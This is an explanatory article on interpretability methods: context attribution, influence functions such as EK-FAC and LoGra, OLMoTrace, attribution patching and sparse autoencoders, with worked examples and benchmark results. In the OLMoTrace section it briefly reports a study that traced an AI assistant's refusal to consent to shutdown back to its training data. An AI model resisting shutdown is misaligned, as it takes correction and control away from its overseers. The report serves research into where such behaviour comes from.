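ProxySHAP can also correct for the proxy model's mistakes, as the regression-adjusted method does for single features. For interactions, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is far greater than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the largest group size. For three-way interactions among 80 sentences, that means far more than 6,400 queries, so the correction is a poor choice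 for most long prompts.

Even when scores can be calculated faster, it remains unclear what a low score means if the model already knows a passage's content. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three language models further on a set of cybersecurity documents. They asked questions accompanied by three passages from those documents and three from documents not used in that training. They ranked the passages before and after the training with ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the before and after rankings had an agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56. When the team adapted the scores to identify which passages the model had trained on, the results were close to guessing.

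Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a system might discard a passage that supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define the task as finding the passages that caused the answer, so a passage should get a low score if the model answered from memory. The scores can be right under that definition, but they are a poor guide to which passages a reader should check. ProxySPEX should have the same problem, since masking a passage does not remove what the model learned in training.

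### Software and use

SPEX joined the shapiq library in version 1.3.0 on 17 June 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of shapiq*. The library now also includes ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX, which shapiq recommends for large numbers of features. The SPEX developers direct users of their original package to the shapiq versions because those are maintained more frequently, according to spectralexplain's *Spectral Explainer*. Code for ContextCite, AttriBoT and FeatureSHAP is also public.

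*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a paper by other researchers, describes SPEX and ProxySPEX as part of a practical route to explaining large models through interactions. It also mentions applications in trading, pedestrian detection and industrial model evaluation, but these concern interaction explanations in general, not ProxySPEX. The work on retrieval systems and software engineering consists of benchmarks and a survey. None of these sources names an organisation that routinely runs one of these methods on live answers, so the methods remain in research use.

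## OLMoTrace and influence functions: tracing answers to training data

Scoring the parts of a prompt doesn't help when a model answers from what it learned in training. If a chatbot with no documents in its prompt gets a date wrong, the error may come from its training data, and a developer may want to know which training documents caused it.

The direct way to test how a training document affects a model's answers is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the answers. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), learned from 3.2 billion documents, so testing each one would take 3.2 billion training runs. Retraining on random subsets takes fewer runs, but ProxySPEX's results on training images still relied on 300,000 existing classifiers.

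Chance is another problem, because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained a small image classifier 40 times on each of 300 random halves of its data. For a typical test image, the variance due to chance was 3.4 times the variance due to the choice of data. Deleting one example usually matters far less than deleting half the data, so retraining once without it would often show very little about its effect.

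### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of a deletion from the finished model, without retraining. The technique comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. For a training document z and an answer q, the score is

g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

The last term, g(z), is the training gradient. It contains the slope of the model's loss on z with respect to each parameter, not each input. The loss is the error that training reduces, and a language model's loss is low when the model gives the actual text a high probability. The test gradient, g(q), contains the corresponding slopes for the answer, so it shows which parameter changes would make the answer more or less likely.

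H is the Hessian, a table of curvatures that measures how quickly the slopes of the average training loss change as the parameters move. When curvature is high, the rest of the training data tightly constrain a parameter, so deleting z barely moves it. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the effect on those parameters and increases it on loosely constrained ones.

For example, a model with two parameters might have a test gradient of (2, 1) and a training gradient of (3, 0.5). Their dot product is 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, almost all of it from the first parameter. If the curvatures are 10 and 0.1, dividing the training gradient by them gives (0.3, 5). The score is then 0.6 + 5 = 5.6, with 89% of it from the second parameter. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the predicted rise in the answer's loss if the training document z were deleted, so a positive score means that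 z made the answer more likely.

The influence function formula assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, which doesn't happen with large networks. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues therefore treat the score as an estimate of how the model would respond if its parameters stayed close to their final values. They expect the score to miss larger changes, such as a model reorganising its internal workings during training.

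### EK-FAC: approximating the inverse

A 7-billion-parameter model has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. An older method, LiSSA, approximates the result in steps that each take at least as much computation as a gradient, and it often needs thousands of them. EK-FAC uses the structure of the network's layers instead. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its own part of the Hessian has 281 trillion entries. EK-FAC handles it as follows:

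1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring curvature that links different layers.
2. Run the model on a sample of text and record how each pair of the layer's inputs varies together, then do the same for the gradients at its outputs. This gives two tables with 34 million numbers in total.
3. Estimate the curvature linking two weights by multiplying the entry for their inputs by the entry for their outputs. This is reasonable because a weight's gradient is itself an input multiplied by an output gradient, but it assumes that the two vary independently.
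4. Use the tables to find 16.8 million independent directions in which the weights can move, and measure the curvature along each one from the data.
5. Add a small constant to each curvature, so that nearly flat directions don't dominate, and divide by the result.

Steps 2 to 4 happen once for each model, and every later question uses their results. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA but computed the inverse step orders of magnitude faster.

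### TRAK and LoGra: shrinking the gradients

Each answer still needs comparing with every training gradient. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, note that computing all those gradients takes roughly as much work as one pass through the training data, which often costs more than $1 million for a large language model. Saving them for reuse would avoid the repetition, but for a million documents and a 7-billion-parameter model, at 4 bytes a number, the full gradients take up

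1,000,000 × 7,000,000,000 × 4 bytes = 28 petabytes.

One million gradients, each shortened to 4,096 four-byte numbers, take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

TRAK shortens gradients by multiplying each one by the same random matrix. Multiplying two shortened gradients gives roughly the same result as multiplying the full ones, and the Hessian shrinks too. However, the random matrix for this example would take 115 terabytes. TRAK's software avoids storing the whole matrix, but Choe and colleagues still ran out of memory when they tried TRAK on models with billions of parameters.

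Their own method, LoGra, shortens a layer's inputs and output gradients before multiplying them. In the example layer above, it cuts each from 4,096 numbers to 64, so their product has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The two matrices that shorten them have about 524,000 entries in total, compared with 69 billion for a single matrix producing a result of the same size. LoGra does this for every layer, so its files are larger than 16 gigabytes. With 200 such layers, a million documents would need about 3.3 terabytes.

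Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of web text. They estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours to compare 256 answers with that text, because it has to recompute the training gradients for each batch of answers. At LoGra's measured speeds, saving the gradients takes about 59 GPU-hours, and comparing 256 answers with them takes less than two. The saved gradients take up 3.5 terabytes. In tests on smaller models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

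*Influcoder* (2026) applies the idea behind FastSHAP to this problem, training a small network to reproduce influence rankings.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) further trained three language models on 512 short passages from Wikipedia. They then deleted 50 of the passages one at a time and repeated the training, keeping everything else the same. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the actual changes in loss on 64 test passages, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The times are for all 64 test passages on one GPU.

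| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 (19 minutes) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.83 (21 minutes) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.76 (28 seconds) | 0.64 (103 seconds) | 0.63 (170 seconds) |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 (17 seconds) | 0.43 (7 minutes) | 0.40 (57 minutes) |
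| EK-FAC, gradients shortened as in LoGra | 0.70 (15 seconds) | 0.42 (50 seconds) | 0.30 (126 seconds) |
| TrackStar, another method with shortened gradients | 0.52 (34 seconds) | 0.33 (5 minutes) | 0.37 (6 minutes) |

EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the final model. AdamW-influence and MAGIC do better because they follow the training run step by step, but this requires a record of the run, which outsiders don't have for most published models. If the scores follow a roughly normal distribution, EK-FAC's correlation of 0.40 on OLMo 3 means it puts two random passages in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

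A more common test, the linear datamodeling score, retrains the model on many random subsets of the data. It adds up the scores of the documents in each subset and checks whether the totals rank the retrained models correctly. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, also on Wikipedia text. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE (which follows training less closely than MAGIC) 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. In a similar setup, Vary and colleagues got 0.46 for EK-FAC after averaging its scores over ten trained models.

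EK-FAC's results on GPT-2 therefore range from 0.26 to 0.70, and a single figure means little without the details of the test. Deleting one passage from an otherwise identical run is probably easier to predict than deleting half the data. Random differences between retrainings also lower the scores. On the image classifier, even a perfect method would score only about 0.77 if researchers averaged five retrainings per subset, as many do.

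All of these tests use short training runs on small datasets. Nobody can afford to pretrain a large model hundreds of times to check the scores, so their accuracy for pretraining data is largely unknown.

### Finding the documents that taught a fact

Researchers can test attribution methods without retraining by teaching a model invented facts, since they then know which documents contain each fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-4B in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), using invented functions that each return a constant. When one document taught each function, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each function, TRAK's top 50 included fewer than 10% of them. On the same two measures, EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query,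 did well throughout, but the functions' unusual names made the right documents easy to find.

The gradient methods failed partly because they average over a whole document, even though only a few tokens state the fact. The usual loss makes this worse by multiplying each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When a model has learned a fact and gives the key token a probability of 0.99, that token's gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size.

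Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens. The share of correct documents found rose by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points across all their tests, depending on the method. They also tried the new loss on an existing set of facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. With TRAK's rankings, the resulting drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40%. Much of the error therefore came from the choice of loss, which takes almost no effort to change.

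*Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document may also score highly because it shares an irrelevant property with the question, such as style, and that earlier studies of pretraining data did not explicitly check for this.

### OLMoTrace: searching for the same words

OLMoTrace searches the training data for phrases that also appear in the model's answer, without using gradients. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for Ai2's OLMo models, whose training data are public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens.

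The search is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "the cat sat on the mat", the order is "cat sat on the mat", "mat", "on the mat", "sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the mat", "the mat". Sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so software can find them by repeatedly ruling out half of the remaining list. About 40 of these steps are enough to search each of the index's 12 parts.

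OLMoTrace then works as follows:

1. From each token of the answer, look up all the text that follows. The index rarely contains it in full, but one of the two entries on either side of where it would be has the longest possible match. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one.
2. Keep the matches least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their tokens are. The number kept is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 for a typical answer.
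3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match.
4. Merge overlapping matches and excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the query.

For 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds. They ran on ordinary processors with 40 terabytes of disk storage. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

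### Why a match is not proof of cause

In one example, OLMo answers that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace finds pages in the training data with the same words. The model could have learned this from any of those pages, or from others that word it differently, so training it without a page that OLMoTrace shows might not change the answer. A phrase can also match by coincidence, especially if it is common.

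A document can also influence an answer without sharing its wording. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to shutdown. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. It shared few words with the refusal, and OLMoTrace would probably miss such a passage. OLMoTrace also works poorly on copied code once someone renames the variables. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did for snippets longer than 15 tokens.

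Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe OLMoTrace as a way to explore where a model may have learned certain phrases. Their examples are checking a fact by opening the original web page, finding out whether a "creative" expression is really new, and seeing whether a calculation already appeared in the training data. They say users should not treat the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it.

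Text search can still help find the causes of an answer by narrowing the list of candidate passages. Grosse and colleagues used a word-based filter to choose some of the passages they scored. Choe and colleagues warn that such a filter can miss passages related in meaning that share few words with the answer.

### Who uses these methods

Ai2 runs OLMoTrace in its public Playground, a website where people can try OLMo models, and has released the core code. Researchers use it too. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found that 86% of the matching text was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its final decisions. To offer the same service, another developer would have to index its full training data, which many companies keep private.

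The only evidence that people use influence functions comes from research. Several free libraries compute them, including Kronfluence for EK-FAC, LogIX for LoGra, and Bergson, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The newest, dattri-LLM, was on average 3.2 times as fast as the best competing library and handled a 110-billion-parameter model on four GPUs.

Safety researchers have used Bergson to find harmful training data. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to identify the 10% of tokens that most improved a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without those tokens raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, while removing random tokens raised it by 0.003. They also describe a study that traced broad misbehaviour in a model to particular training examples. Removing these examples reduced the misbehaviour at least as much as removing those flagged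 by a leading classifier of harmful text.

Choe and colleagues hope that influence scores could help to credit or pay the people whose work trains language models. That would require more accurate scores than finding suspicious documents does. A developer can check a short list of suspicious documents by reading them or by retraining the model without them, but a payment scheme would have to rely on scores for millions of documents that nobody has checked.

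## Attribution patching: estimating many internal causes at once

Influence functions trace an answer to training data, but a developer may also want to know which parts of the trained model produced it. Activation patching tests this directly by running the model on two similar prompts, copying one activation from the first run into the second, and measuring how the output changes. Researchers also call it causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024).

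Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses a prompt about John and Mary going to a shop, which breaks off after "John gave the bag to", and a second prompt in which Mary gives the bag instead. A model should complete the first with "Mary" and the second with "John". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is a standard test for patching methods. The output measure is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose this difference is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. If copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second raises the difference to 0, that head's output closes half the gap.

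The test only finds parts that behave differently on the two prompts. The next word should be a name in both prompts, so a head that detects this has nearly the same activation in both runs, and copying that activation from one run to the other barely changes the output.

Activation patching is slow because it needs a separate run for each place tested in the model. If each attention head at each token counts as one place, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 102,400 places to test on a 100-token prompt. At 50 milliseconds a run, that takes 85 minutes for one pair of prompts and six days for 100 pairs. Models have far more neurons than heads. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion places to test when patching neurons in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

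### Replacing the runs with a gradient

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Let m(a) be the output measure in the second run when one activation has the value a. The activation's own value there is a₂, and its value in the first run is a₁. Activation patching measures m(a₁) − m(a₂). If the change is small, the curve m stays close to its tangent at a₂, so

m(a₁) − m(a₂) ≈ (a₁ − a₂) · ∇m(a₂),

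where ∇m(a₂) is the gradient. A head's output is a list of numbers, so the right-hand side is a dot product, like the one in the influence function.

One forward run on each prompt gives a₁ and a₂ for every place in the model, and one backward pass on the second prompt gives every slope. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward run, so the total equals about four forward runs instead of 102,400. Nanda, who began this work at Anthropic, estimated a 30,000-fold speedup for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

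Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for the connections between parts. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections. EAP estimates each connection's effect by multiplying the change in one part's output by the gradient at the other part's input.

### Where the approximation breaks

The best-understood failure is saturated attention. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from different tokens. It sets the weights by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token it can draw on, then applying softmax, a function that turns the scores into weights that sum to 1.

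Suppose the first of two tokens has an attention score 6 points higher than the second, which gives it an attention weight of 0.998. Patching its key lowers its score by 8 points, leaving it 2 points behind, and its weight falls by 0.88 to 0.12. But at the original score, the weight changes by only about 0.0025 per point. Attribution patching therefore predicts a fall of only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, which makes the key look unimportant.

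Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a second failure, which occurs when an activation's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose an activation raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

The approximation is also poor for large changes. Nanda found it decent for the outputs of single attention heads but bad for the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

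These errors can be large. For connections, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice the size of those effects. Reliability also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots and found no significant correlation between attribution patching and activation patching for one of them, π0.5.

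Underestimates do more harm than overestimates. Researchers can catch an overestimated attention head by checking it with activation patching, but they may never check one that was underestimated and ranked low. Zhang and Wang (2026) give an example in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, from GPT-2 on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Activation patching ranked a head that detects repeated names seventh in importance, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

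### AtP*: recomputing attention

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, makes two changes. First, for queries and keys, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example above, it would start from the true fall of 0.88 in the weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward runs.

The other change deals with opposing effects that cancel out. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the estimates. If the blocked layer carried one of two opposing effects, the other shows up in the estimate. A 32-layer model needs 32 extra backward passes, which brings the total computation to about that of 70 forward runs.

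Kramár and colleagues measured how many runs it takes to find the parts with the largest true effects when researchers test parts with activation patching in order of estimated importance. They did not report correlations between the estimates and activation patching. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching beat all the other fast methods they tried, and AtP* missed fewer important parts than the plain method. The tasks included IOI and naming the country a city is in. The attention fix brought most of the improvement on the city task. For neurons averaged over many prompts, they recommend the plain method, because cancellation tends to affect different parts on different prompts.

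AtP* can still miss parts with large effects, so it comes with a check. The check patches random groups of the low-ranked parts and uses the results to put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect could be.

### RelP: changing the backward pass

Relevance patching, or RelP (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. It takes no more passes than attribution patching. RelP treats some nonlinear steps as simple multiplications during the backward pass. For example, a normalisation step divides a list of numbers by a measure of their spread. An ordinary gradient includes the way a patch would change that divisor, while RelP holds the divisor fixed.

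The table shows how well attribution patching and RelP, in that order, correlate with activation patching on 100 IOI prompts. MLP layers are the parts of a language model that process each token separately.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
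| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP helps most where attribution patching is weakest. But its correlations are much lower on Qwen2 7B, the largest of the eight models tested, and all these figures come from a single task. RelP also needs suitable rules for each type of layer, so a new model design may take extra work.

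### EAP-IG and curvature corrections

EAP-IG applies Integrated Gradients to connections. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, blend the two prompts' input numbers in five proportions, compute the gradient for each blend and average the results. This takes about five times as much gradient computation as EAP. In the attention example, the slopes at five points between the two scores average 0.097, which predicts a fall of 0.78, close to the true fall of 0.88.

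Hanna and colleagues judged EAP-IG by how faithful its circuits were. A circuit is a set of parts and connections within a model that carries out a task. It is faithful if the model behaves the same when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the other prompt. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although circuits based on exact patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

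Zhang and Wang instead add a correction for curvature, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian of the output measure. In the attention example, a single correction raises the predicted fall from 0.02 to only 0.10. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one raises it to 0.92. The correction needs separate backward passes for each head, so it loses much of attribution patching's speed.

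They compared it with a version of Integrated Gradients that treats each head separately and so needs far more computation than EAP-IG. The table gives the average error for the five most important parts, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
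| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, recalling facts | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 20% | 8% | 4% | Too slow |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53% | 51% | 49% | Too slow |

The correction works well for IOI on most models but barely reduces the error on Llama recall tasks, which remains about half the range. On Pythia 410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error.

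Zhang and Wang also argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the nonlinearity at the patched part. When they corrected the estimates for neurons using only the curvature of each neuron's activation function, the error exceeded 750%. This doesn't rule out the attention fix in AtP*, which their comparison left out and which recalculates the attention weights instead of estimating their curvature.

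### Correcting estimates with a few exact runs

A researcher with time for some exact runs would normally spend them on the parts with the highest estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, show that it can be better to spend a few elsewhere. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the fact that errors on a given prompt often point in the same direction:

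1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer with attribution patching.
2. Run the exact test on a small sample, drawn evenly from neurons with high, medium and low estimates.
3. Find the median error in the sample and add it to the estimates for all untested neurons.
4. Spend the remaining runs on the neurons with the highest estimates and use their exact values.

On Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this method used 256 exact runs per layer and cut the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on the highest estimates alone. On Qwen3 32B, it cut the error by 14% to 18%. The random sample is essential, because results got worse in eight of nine settings when the team used the median error of the highest-ranked neurons instead.

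The time saved depends on the task. On IOI, Guided-AP was 7.9 times faster than testing the top neurons at bringing the total error on Gemma below 1% of the total effect. On subject–verb agreement, testing the top neurons was faster, and on factual recall Guided-AP did not get the error below that threshold.

Guided-AP can also learn each part's typical error from earlier prompts and correct for it. This reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall but increased it by 52% on IOI with Qwen2.5 7B, so a correction learned on one set of prompts needs checking on another.

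### Comparing methods on one benchmark

These studies use different measures, so their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It keeps the connections that a method ranks highest as a circuit, at sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and replaces the activations of the rest with those from the other prompt. The score is the average gap, across all sizes, between the circuit's preference for the right answer and the full model's, so 0 is perfect.

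*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) adds results from a competition on the same benchmark. The last two rows below are competition entries. One averages the scores from four methods, and the other drops connections whose scores change sign between samples of the data.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, easy science questions |
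|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – | – |
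| Dropping unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with blended prompts performed best on average across the benchmark, but plain EAP matched or beat it on all three Llama tasks shown here. Blending activations layer by layer takes longer, because the computation also grows with the number of layers, and it is not reliably better. The results do not cover AtP* or RelP.

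Exact activation patching did badly on Qwen2.5, even though the other methods approximate it. One possible reason is its slowness, which led Mueller and colleagues to run it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, while isolating a circuit removes thousands at once, and their effects may not add up. Approximating activation patching more closely therefore doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

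*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that replacing activations with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt may produce different circuits for the same model and task. The benchmark compares all methods on the same fixed prompt pairs.

### Who uses it

Researchers mainly use attribution patching to decide what to test with exact methods. Nanda recommends it for generating hypotheses, and Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter before activation patching. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses similar estimates to screen all of a model's heads and neurons, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses EAP-IG and RelP to study circuits at scale. According to Zhang and Wang, attribution patching has also become a standard step in large-scale circuit tracing, including Anthropic's attribution graphs. These are all research uses. Code for EAP-IG and RelP is public.

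Tan, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, try to avoid a separate search for each task. They train a network in advance on circuits from many combinations of models and tasks, just as FastSHAP trains one in advance to explain input features.

None of these methods explains what the parts do. A well-known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, cited in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, has 26 attention heads to interpret.

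## Sparse autoencoders and single neurons: finding readable parts inside a model

To make circuits easier to interpret, researchers have looked for parts of a model that they can describe in a few words. The obvious candidates are the neurons in a model's MLP layers. Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers called its output vector. For every token, the model multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

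If each neuron stood for one concept, a team could label every neuron once and reuse the labels to explain every answer. For several years, most interpretability researchers thought neurons couldn't be labeled this way, so they trained sparse autoencoders to find parts that could. A set of sparse autoencoders for one model can have more parameters than the model. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are readable, which would make much of this work unnecessary.

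### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous unreadable neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls that neurons in language models looked even harder to read. In 2023, Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

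The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Researchers demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data and published the work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for interpretability research.

For example, suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

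dogs (1, 0), cars (−0.5, 0.87), poetry (−0.5, −0.87).

A text about cars, at strength 2, produces the activation (−1, 1.73). A text about poetry at the same strength would also have −1 as its first number, so you need both numbers to identify the concept. This method can fail when concepts occur together. A text about both dogs and cars, each at strength 1, produces (0.5, 0.87), which is also the activation for poetry at strength −1. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely appear together.

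### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts from the activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of scores f, one for each internal feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those scores:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one internal feature, and researchers call the set of these directions a dictionary.

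In the standard version, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The second penalises the total of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training keeps the decoder's directions at a fixed length, because otherwise shrinking the scores and lengthening the directions would lower the penalty.

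In the example above, suppose the offsets are zero and the encoder and decoder both use the three concept directions. For the activation (−1, 1.73), the encoder calculates −1 for dogs, 2 for cars and −1 for poetry. ReLU leaves only the 2 for cars, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. Scores of 1, 3 and 1 would also rebuild it, because the three directions sum to zero. The penalty favours the simpler description because it is 2λ for the cars score alone and 5λ for the three scores.

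When dogs and cars occur together at strength 1, the encoder gives each a score of only 0.5, so the rebuilt activation is half as large as it should be. Real autoencoders also rebuild activations imperfectly, and an explanation based on their features omits whatever they fail to rebuild.

The first sparse autoencoder described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, in 2023, decomposed a single layer of 512 neurons. Eight months later, Anthropic (2024) reported extending the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models.

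### The size of the dictionary

Suppose a team trains a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on a model whose activations are 4,096 numbers wide. The encoder and decoder each need 65,536 × 4,096 weights, so the autoencoder has about 537 million parameters. Training one for each of 32 layers brings the total to about 17 billion, more than twice as many as an 8-billion-parameter model has.

Training the 32 autoencoders also takes more computation than running the model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes two. Training the autoencoders therefore takes about 103 billion operations per token, compared with 16 billion for running the model on the same text.

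Some designs reduce this arithmetic. A top-k autoencoder keeps only the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If k is 64, the decoder needs about 262,000 multiplications per token instead of 268 million, but the encoder still has to score every feature. Switch autoencoders reduce the encoder's work by dividing the features into groups and choosing one group for each activation. With 16 groups, the encoder does about a sixteenth of the work. It still has just as many parameters to store, and several groups may learn the same concept.

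### Shared dictionaries

The simplest way to save work is to use sparse autoencoders that someone else has trained. Google DeepMind released a set called Gemma Scope for its open Gemma 2 models, and the OpenMOSS group released Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the narrower Llama Scope autoencoders has 32,768 features, eight times the length of the activation vectors it is trained on. A full set at this size, covering the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs in all 32 layers, has about 26 billion parameters, but only one team has to train it.

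Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up these features without running anything. Its page for feature 22,826 in one Llama Scope dictionary shows the label "instances of the word 'clean' and its variants", which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote. Visitors can also request a new label or find features with similar directions.

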